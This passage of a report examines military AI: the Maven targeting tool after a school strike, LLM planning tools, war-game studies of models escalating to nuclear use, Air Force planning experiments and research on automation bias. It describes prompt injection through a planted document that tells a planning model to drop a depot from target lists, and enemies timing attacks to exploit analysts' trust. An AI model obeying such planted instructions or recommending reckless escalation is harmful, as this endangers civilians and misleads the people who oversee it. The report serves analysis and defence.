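Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity near potential targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

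This is a better use of imperfect software than searching for targets. Suppose that ten of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings, and that a checking tool catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would raise about 59 flags, of which only nine, or 15%, would be right. That precision would be dangerous in a target finder if people acted on its flags without checking. If each false flag took an hour to clear, the checking tool would add about 50 hours of work, and it could prevent nine attacks on civilian buildings.

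The benefit depends on how people respond to the flags. If commanders bypassed warnings in February because they were rushed, more warnings may not change their behaviour, and frequent false alarms might make it worse. A stricter design would block a strike until a named person had recorded why the flag was wrong. The published account of the changes doesn't include such a rule.

Open-source checks also have gaps. The Minab school was easy to find because it had a website and a label on online maps, but a village clinic may have neither. An opponent can also spoof such a check by labelling a barracks as a school on a public map. Analysts should therefore treat a label as a reason to check recent imagery or other sources before deciding either way.

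The main weakness is still outdated records in the military's authoritative databases. Maven can't correct them, so an analyst who notices an error in Maven must get it fixed elsewhere. Otherwise the false entry could return in the next target list or mislead another command that uses the same database. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will cause deadly errors. Nobody has published a test of how many known errors the new version catches. Such a test would be fairly easy to run by adding converted buildings to a practice target list and counting how many the software and its users find.

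### An inquiry without published findings

The Pentagon announced an independent investigation in March and assigned it to an unnamed general from outside Central Command. Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. The general submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April, according to lawmakers. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

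By comparison, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened. Minab may be harder to explain because the errors go back years and involve several organisations. A US official told CNN that Central Command had needed time to examine those errors. That is a reason for a long final report, but it doesn't explain why the government has not stated the basic facts, which the damage assessment had reportedly established within a week.

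Cohen's sources also say that the military skipped a standard third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. This review almost always follows a notable strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. The sources say it could have run alongside the investigation, while a US official said the investigation was meant to replace it. Because the DIA had supplied the outdated data, there was a case for asking somebody else to judge its part, but the agency could still have checked its other records for the same kind of error.

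Central Command also restricted access to the interviews to a handful of officers, according to the same sources, although commanders still carrying out strikes could have used the information to avoid another mistake. The changes to Maven suggest that some lessons were still passed on. Outsiders can't tell whether they were the right lessons, because the Pentagon hasn't published the causes it found or the evidence for them.

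## Planning errors in war games, exercises and procurement

The attackers at Minab were wrong about one fact, how a building was used, which a visitor could have checked. A military plan depends on many such facts and also on a guess about what the enemy will do, which nobody can check in advance. Klare reports that Maven generated courses of action for US strike units in the Iran war, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Most public evidence about the quality of machine-made plans comes from war games, a series of Air Force experiments, and the record of a company that sells forecasts.

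### How a language model writes a plan

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the request $x$ and the text so far, and the software picks one and repeats the process. The probability of a whole plan made up of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is therefore

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

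A planning tool built around such a model might work like this:

1. The software collects the commander's orders, recent intelligence reports and tables of available forces and weapons, and puts the relevant parts into the request.
2. The model drafts several plans, each naming units, routes, timings and weapons.
3. Ordinary programs check whatever they can calculate, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel.
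4. The software ranks the remaining plans, and the staff choose, change or reject them.

A high probability means that the text resembles what usually follows such a request, but it may still be false. The model may therefore give a missile a range that appears in none of the tables. Such inventions are called hallucinations. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models hallucinated in answering roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those rates would be far too high for planning, but a planning tool doesn't have to rely on the model's memory. Giving the model checked documents to work from is a well-established way to reduce hallucination.

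Even a low error rate adds up over a long plan. If a plan relies on 40 facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, about a third of its plans will contain at least one mistake. The model can also omit relevant information, such as a weather report that rules out the chosen weapon. Omissions are harder to notice than invented facts because every statement in the plan may be correct.

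Planning tools can be sensitive to wording. An officer who asks for options "before the enemy escapes" may get more aggressive plans than one who asks for options "for the coming week", even if both supply the same intelligence. The same request can also produce different plans, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.

An enemy can spoof the tool by planting false reports, such as a fake radio message about a mined bridge, though these might fool a human planner just as easily. A planted document can also contain an instruction telling the model to leave a certain depot out of every target list. This is the text equivalent of the misleading signs that diverted drones in the laboratory. Kane and Chaudhry want independent testers to try such attacks on each new version of a model, but they cite no results for a military system.

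Plans also repeat misidentifications from their sources, such as the outdated Minab record. Better data can correct a false record but can't remove all uncertainty about the enemy. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. Past games show how often the opponent has played rock, but the opponent has yet to choose the next move.

### Language models in war games

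Researchers have tested how language models choose between military options by having them play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents.

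The newer study *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites both findings in its literature review. Kenneth Payne of King's College London objected that such studies mostly used one-off decisions or simplified payoffs, so the players had no chance to build a reputation or learn about each other. He set three models from 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, in scenarios that ranged from a dispute over resources to a threat to the regime's survival.

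In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and told only the side whose action it had replaced.

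| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won against rivals, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

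Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, so the last row of the table is misleading in making it look like the most dangerous model. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both to the maximum. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices, which contradicts his main text. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that chose all-out war.

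GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline. The highest level it reached in a typical game rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, without a deadline to 900, beyond the threshold for threatening a strategic strike, with one. Few games were played. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its twelve games against rivals, all six would land in the deadline games about 3% of the time. Payne also acknowledges that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. The best test would be to run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

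The models predicted each other fairly well, except when it mattered most. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and expected at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini 3 Flash noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. This is distribution shift in a planning problem, because the opponent stopped following the pattern of its earlier turns.

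It's hard to tell whether newer models are safer planners than those of 2024, because the studies used different games. Models of GPT-5.2's generation still tended to escalate and were still sensitive to framing. But models from different companies now differ so much that "language models escalate" is too crude a summary. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne also found that the three models behaved much like their predecessors in an earlier tournament based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's cooperative, so some of these differences may persist across generations. All three companies have since released newer models, which would need to play the same games before anyone could tell whether they have improved.

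Payne's 95% rate of nuclear use is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. The games had winners, and some of the scenario texts encouraged action. In one, a side read that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne suggests that the models' training may have made them unable to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game may also explain why they didn't concede. Human players might also have refused to concede in the same game, but the tournament had none, so it can't show how much the models' behaviour differed from that of humans.

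A real command also has a staff, allies, lawyers and a commander who must face the consequences. As Payne says, nobody proposes to let a language model make nuclear decisions. A model that recommends a strike in a game may have anything from no effect to a large one on a real headquarters, depending on whether officers reject its advice or adopt it without much thought. Simulations between models leave out the officers' decision.

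The war games are more useful as a guide to testing. An evaluator who ran only the games without deadlines would have approved GPT-5.2 as cautious. Armed forces could give a planning tool the same intelligence with several deadlines and wordings, and check whether any changes in its recommendations have a good military reason.

### Machine and human plans in the Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared machine-made plans with human ones in three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the first involved working out which actions, such as attacking or resupplying an object, were possible and allowed. The Air Force said AI sped up this work sevenfold without adding mistakes.

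DASH-2, held in the summer, focused on matching weapons and aircraft to targets. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude, a senior officer on the project, told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute.

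Official accounts of the software's quality conflict. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* put its accuracy "on par with human performance". Days later, General Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. This was an error of omission, although The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations. The weapon and the target were both real, so only someone who considered the weather would have noticed the problem.

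Both accounts may be true, since human plans can be poor too. The Air Force hasn't said what share of the human plans in DASH-2 were workable. In its release, it described one case in which 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and said a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. That is encouraging for developers, but they knew what to adjust only because somebody had already found the errors.

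Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid. A crew that spent 30 seconds checking each solution would need two and a half hours per problem, which would cancel out the time the software saved. In practice a crew would look at only the first few, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of solutions.

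DASH-3, held in the autumn, used harder problems. American, British and Canadian crews had to plan an airstrike, redirect aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange radio signal and protect a Navy ship that was adrift. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

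In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said the organisers had deliberately taken the human crews outside their normal training and put them under stress, which made the comparison harder on them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, from the commander's general intentions to tables of missiles and jammers, and many people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. This time-consuming work by people contributed to the tool's score.

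The 97% is also the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48% describes the human plans in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results inflates its score. If seven tools all had a true rate of 80% and each produced 30 plans, the best one would typically score about 90% by luck. An effect of that size can't explain the 49-point gap, so the best tool probably did outperform these crews on these problems. But the result is weak evidence of how an average tool would perform, or how experienced planners would do on familiar work with their usual systems.

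The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the judges or says whether they knew which plans came from machines. This matters because "tactically valid" is a matter of opinion in hard cases, and a neatly formatted plan may look better than a hurried one. The plans were not tested against an enemy, so the 97% is the share that judges thought could work.

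DASH-3 also can't show whether developers had fixed the weather problem. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, a commander of the host unit, told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus, while Ohlund said it was not a primary one. Henley said the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields by hand. A tool that correctly reroutes aircraft from closed airfields may still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

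Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations. The published accounts don't say how many plans the team checked or which tools used language models. If the team had checked 100 plans from a language model and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 strikes a day, a 3% rate would produce about ten plans a day with hallucinations, assuming one plan per strike.

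Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Starting from such a plan saves time only if finding and fixing the missing 20% takes less work than planning from scratch.

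### Why a bad plan is harder to catch than a wrong label

When a commander chooses a plan, staff can check whether it is feasible, for example whether the aircraft can reach the target and the weapon works in cloud, but they can't check whether it will succeed, because that depends on things that haven't happened yet. When a model labels a truck "launcher", by contrast, the label is already right or wrong, and a better picture can show which.

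The outcome doesn't fully show whether a plan was good either, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and a poor one can succeed against a weak enemy. If two plans had true success rates of 60% and 50%, analysts would need to try each about 385 times under similar conditions to tell them apart with the same error rates as for the retrained recognition models. A commander carries out one plan, once, and never learns how the rejected ones would have turned out.

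Simulation provides the missing repetitions, but only if the simulated enemy behaves like the real one. Probasco and colleagues cite research from 2022 which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. They contrast this with weather forecasting, which is reliable only about a week ahead despite plentiful measurements and well-understood laws. A tool trained to plan in a flawed simulation may do well there by exploiting the flaws, and tests in the same simulation wouldn't reveal this.

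An enemy who learns how the tool plans can make its advice worse. For example, suppose an attacker can use a northern or a southern road, and the enemy has enough troops to block only one. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Enemy blocks north | Enemy blocks south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 40% | 80% |
| Attack south | 60% | 30% |

If the enemy has so far blocked each road equally often, the north road looks better, with an average success rate of 60% against 45% for the other. A tool trained on that record will recommend the north road every time. Once the enemy notices, it blocks the north road and the success rate falls to 40%. An attacker who chooses at random, taking the north road three times in seven on average, succeeds 51% of the time whichever road the enemy blocks. The tool's advice was correct for the data it had, so no check of the data would have exposed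 the problem.

More plans give some protection if the staff can recognise the workable ones. Suppose a crew has three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being workable, the human rate in DASH-3. The chance that at least one is workable is $1-0.52^3$, or 86%. If the crew can't tell the plans apart and picks at random, its chance of getting a workable one is still 48%, and would be the same with ten plans or 300.

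### Rhombus and the sale of predictions

Forecasts are easier to evaluate than plans because the predicted event eventually happens or doesn't. Buyers can still rely on a few impressive stories. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, published an investigation of one supplier, Rhombus Power, on October 29, 2026.

According to POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, Rhombus said its software had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India, often weeks ahead. Its best-known claim was about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which chief executive Anshu Roy said the software had forecast "months in advance almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, he said the forecast was accurate within 12 hours. An Associated Press story carried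 by Fortune (2024) stated as fact that Rhombus had predicted the invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty.

An 80% probability that Russia would invade at some point is much easier to get right than a date, and a date correct to within 12 hours is remarkable if it was the only one the software gave. To judge the claim, a buyer would need the original forecast, proof of when Rhombus made it, and any other dates the software proposed.

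POGO drew on former employees, government officials, emails and military assessments, and found that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. Staff at one or more military commands believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures. Its advisers included Michèle Flournoy, a former Obama administration official, whom Roy asked for help when a contract was at risk. Rhombus nonetheless won a contract worth up to $200 million. A former vice president has sued the company, alleging among other things that it mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of products it sold abroad. Rhombus says an outside law firm found no evidence for those allegations.

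The Ukraine forecast could have been correct even if the complaints about the company's products in general are justified. Its work on a 2019 operation called Sable Spear was easier to check. The company used AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases, and an investigator can compare a summary with its source documents on the same day. The Defense Intelligence Agency's AI director at the time said the job would have been impossible without AI.

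Roy also claimed, in a podcast interview that The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* cites, that about 25,000 of roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate. That is 78%, but the figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. If a country launches missiles on 30 days of the year, someone who predicts "no launch" every day will be right 92% of the time and never give a warning.

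A standard way to score forecasts that come as probabilities is the Brier score,

$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Giving the long-run chance of a launch, 8%, every day of that year would score about 0.075, so a useful product has to score less than that. The calculation must include every forecast, because a company that reports only its successes can make any product look good.

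Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks provided by vendors. An independent test of forecasting software would be cheap. The vendor would give a government tester each forecast before the event, worded precisely enough to score. The tester would then compare a year's results with those of human analysts and with the long-run rate of such events.

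## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Software that flags the wrong vehicle or drafts an unworkable plan does little harm if the person reviewing its output notices the mistake. Researchers can measure how often people notice by giving volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. Reviewers may follow bad advice, as the Patriot crew did when it trusted a wrong classification and shot down the Tornado, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, acted against data that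 were largely right.

### How much a reviewer can add

When the software flags 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles, only 15% of its alarms are right. If a reviewer approves 95% of the true alarms and rejects 80% of the false ones, about 86 launchers and 99 other vehicles remain, and precision rises to 46%. If the reviewer approves as many launchers but rejects only 20% of the false alarms, 396 other vehicles remain. Precision is then 18%, hardly better than the 15% without review, even though a person has approved every target.

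If the reviewer passes a share $p_T$ of true alarms and a share $p_F$ of false ones, the ratio of true to false alarms changes as follows:

$$\left(\frac{\text{true}}{\text{false}}\right)_{\text{after}}=\left(\frac{\text{true}}{\text{false}}\right)_{\text{before}}\times\frac{p_T}{p_F}.$$

The first reviewer improves the ratio by a factor of 4.75, the second by a factor of only 1.19. A reviewer who distrusts the software and rejects half of its recommendations, right or wrong, doesn't improve the ratio at all, because doing so halves the number of wrongly approved targets but also loses half the launchers.

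Even the better reviewer may do worse in practice, because someone who works from the same data as the software can be fooled by the same decoy or outdated record. If 300 of the 495 false alarms came from such shared errors, and the reviewer rejected only 10% of those but still rejected 80% of the rest, 309 false alarms would get through and precision would fall from 46% to 22%.

| Review | Launchers passed (of 90) | Other vehicles passed (of 495) | Precision |
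|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Rejects 20% of false alarms | 86 | 396 | 18% |
| Rejects 80%, but shares the model's data on 300 of them | 86 | 309 | 22% |
| Rejects 80% of all false alarms | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| Two such reviewers with independent errors | 81 | 20 | 80% |

The last row requires the second reviewer to have different evidence.

### Random advice about aircraft and drone strikes

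Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip, and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random.

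People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. This figure includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so it does not show how often people abandoned correct answers. Random advice contradicts a person's answer about half the time, so if people seldom changed an answer that the adviser supported, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

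The average practice score was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many participants had little accuracy to lose by following a random adviser. The 23% figure is therefore better evidence of people's willingness to defer than of the harm deferring does.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on the AI's advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25%, while it was 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong. Harder rounds and the "extensively tested" label each made people slightly more likely to switch.

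Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference in a simulated drone war. They tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

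When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58% of the time and the online group 67%. The students' accuracy was 72% before the advice and 54% after the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. If the students' initial accuracy was the same in every round, they would have abandoned about half of their correct answers when the robot contradicted them.

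People deferred to the robot more often when they were unsure of their answer or thought the robot was intelligent. They were less willing to reverse their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and a humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a machine that displayed text.

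The online participants thought they were deferring to a better judge, which is a sensible thing to do. On a five-point scale, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 and their own at 2.9. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but nobody learned which answers were right, so participants had no good way to tell that its advice was worthless. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2020 experiment in which some participants heard that an AI had named a particular person as a terrorist. Of these, 35% named the same person, and one participant explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie". Nobody in the group without that advice chose that person.

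### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In newer experiments, people chose whether to consult the AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could ask GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for help. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, each with a short explanation, so the model's age matters less here than in a test of its ability.

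In the first experiment, people who asked the AI for help followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Participants without the AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, call this "cognitive surrender", meaning a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. The higher confidence suggests that most people hadn't noticed the errors. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes users as relying on the AI even when they know it is wrong, but the experiments don't show that.

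These puzzle-solvers performed similarly to the weaker reviewer in the launcher example. Someone who passed 93% of true alarms and 80% of false ones would raise precision from 15% to about 17%. Solving puzzles differs from reviewing satellite images, but a reviewer who rejects only a fifth of false alarms is a realistic possibility.

### Cadets and military personnel

Military training may help. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

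The analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could determine the answer by looking carefully. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful. The number of rounds in the calculation matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the AI disagreed with the participant. The calculation therefore seems to count people who were already right as having rejected the advice. For a similar reason, the rates for wrong advice probably understate how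 often people gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They receive military training and lessons on AI, but they also scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely cause but acknowledge they can't prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training against automation bias could be effective. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to receive the training or not.

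The largest study of military personnel found the opposite result from the student experiments. *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026) used a close replica of an AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The article argues that people often claim that automation bias affects targeting without evidence for it.

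This finding seriously challenges the idea that soldiers simply accept what the software recommends. But reviewers can become more reluctant to approve strikes without getting better at detecting errors. If they distrust all of the software's targets equally, they will approve fewer bad strikes and fewer good ones, and the share of approved strikes that are correct will stay the same. They may also trust human intelligence officers too much. To show that reviewers catch errors, an experiment has to include targets known to be false and report how many of them reviewers reject.

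Other research measures officers' attitudes. For example, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI. Survey answers may not predict what an officer does when a recommendation is wrong.

### How far the results carry over to combat

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that the public could reasonably stand in for the military, because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification and there was no reason to expect them to perform differently. The cadet study weakens that argument, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

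Several features of the experiments may exaggerate how readily analysts defer to machines. Participants in the drone simulation could not look at the marked photographs again, while an analyst can usually reopen an image, compare it with an older one or ask a colleague. Analysts are also more familiar with the work, and they know that a mistake could kill someone.

Other features of the experiments may understate how much people defer to machines. No volunteer had been awake for 20 hours or had a commander demanding more targets, as described by one Israeli officer who recalled spending 20 seconds on each name. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that careers matter too, because a commander who follows the software and is wrong can plead that he used the most advanced tool available, while one who overrides it and is wrong may look reckless. Kahn and colleagues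 add that staff might be told in official procedures to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Tests of individual judgment would not detect that problem.

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also received wrong advice half the time. A good system might be wrong in one recommendation in a hundred, which gives reviewers less reason to check each one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore make each remaining error harder for people to catch, though the total number of errors could still fall.

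The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can lead people to abandon correct answers, but they don't establish how often this happens in combat. It is still unknown whether a real targeting cell rejects 20% or 80% of false alarms, and the rate probably differs between planned strikes and strikes on fleeting targets.

### Haste, fading skill and a patient enemy

Time pressure makes people less able to correct the machine even if it doesn't make them trust it more. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. People working alone solved 33% of the puzzles, compared with 47% without a limit. Those who asked the AI followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). But across the three experiments, when people under a time limit received a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one in only 6% of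 cases. Correct AI answers offset much of the effect of the time limit, so the AI's accuracy matters more under a deadline.

Regular use of AI may also erode the skill that reviewers need. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its errors without its help, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. If analysts learn in this way, their mistakes will increasingly resemble the model's, and their review will become less independent the longer they use it. Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring its users for such effects.

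Experience doesn't reliably protect against this either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

An enemy who understands these habits can exploit them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that a successful attack must both fool the model and get the person to accept the result. If the software is right for the first few tasks, users check it less carefully and can then miss a large error. Their simulations suggest that a few well-timed attacks can do more damage than constant ones, since obvious errors make people stop relying on the software.

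An enemy could keep its best decoys in storage until analysts had come to trust the software. Suppose it then puts out 40 decoys, and the model flags them all as targets. A reviewer who still rejects 80% of false alarms would approve eight of them, while one who now rejects only 20% would approve 32. The enemy could also cause so many obvious false alarms that analysts start ignoring true ones. Fan and colleagues tested their idea only on simulated users, so the size of the effect in real people is uncertain. They found that only nine of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples dealt meaningfully with such human factors.

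### What improves review

The clearest experimental improvement came from combining feedback with a reward. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the AI's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed 92% of its right ones. In the launcher example, those rates would give a precision of about 23%. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback did more.

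Feedback of this kind is scarce in war, because it may be months before anyone knows whether a target matched its description in the file. Armed forces could provide some by mixing images with known answers into analysts' normal work and telling the analysts afterwards how they did. The test images should include decoys and converted buildings, since a reviewer who rejects only obvious mistakes would otherwise score well.

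Training alone addresses only part of the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) attributes automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. A well-trained analyst who has a misleading display and only a minute per target may still approve most of the machine's recommendations.

Displayed uncertainty can help if it is accurate. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the labels reflected real test results. But the advice was random under both labels, so the cadets were responding to a false assurance. An uncalibrated confidence score of "90%" on a targeting screen could mislead analysts in the same way.

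Explanations carry a similar risk. In *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced aversion, which is useful when the recommendations are good but would be harmful if people also became readier to accept bad ones. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short rationale with every wrong answer, and most people who asked for help accepted the answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. An explanation is therefore most useful if it points to something the analyst can check, such as the date and source of the record.

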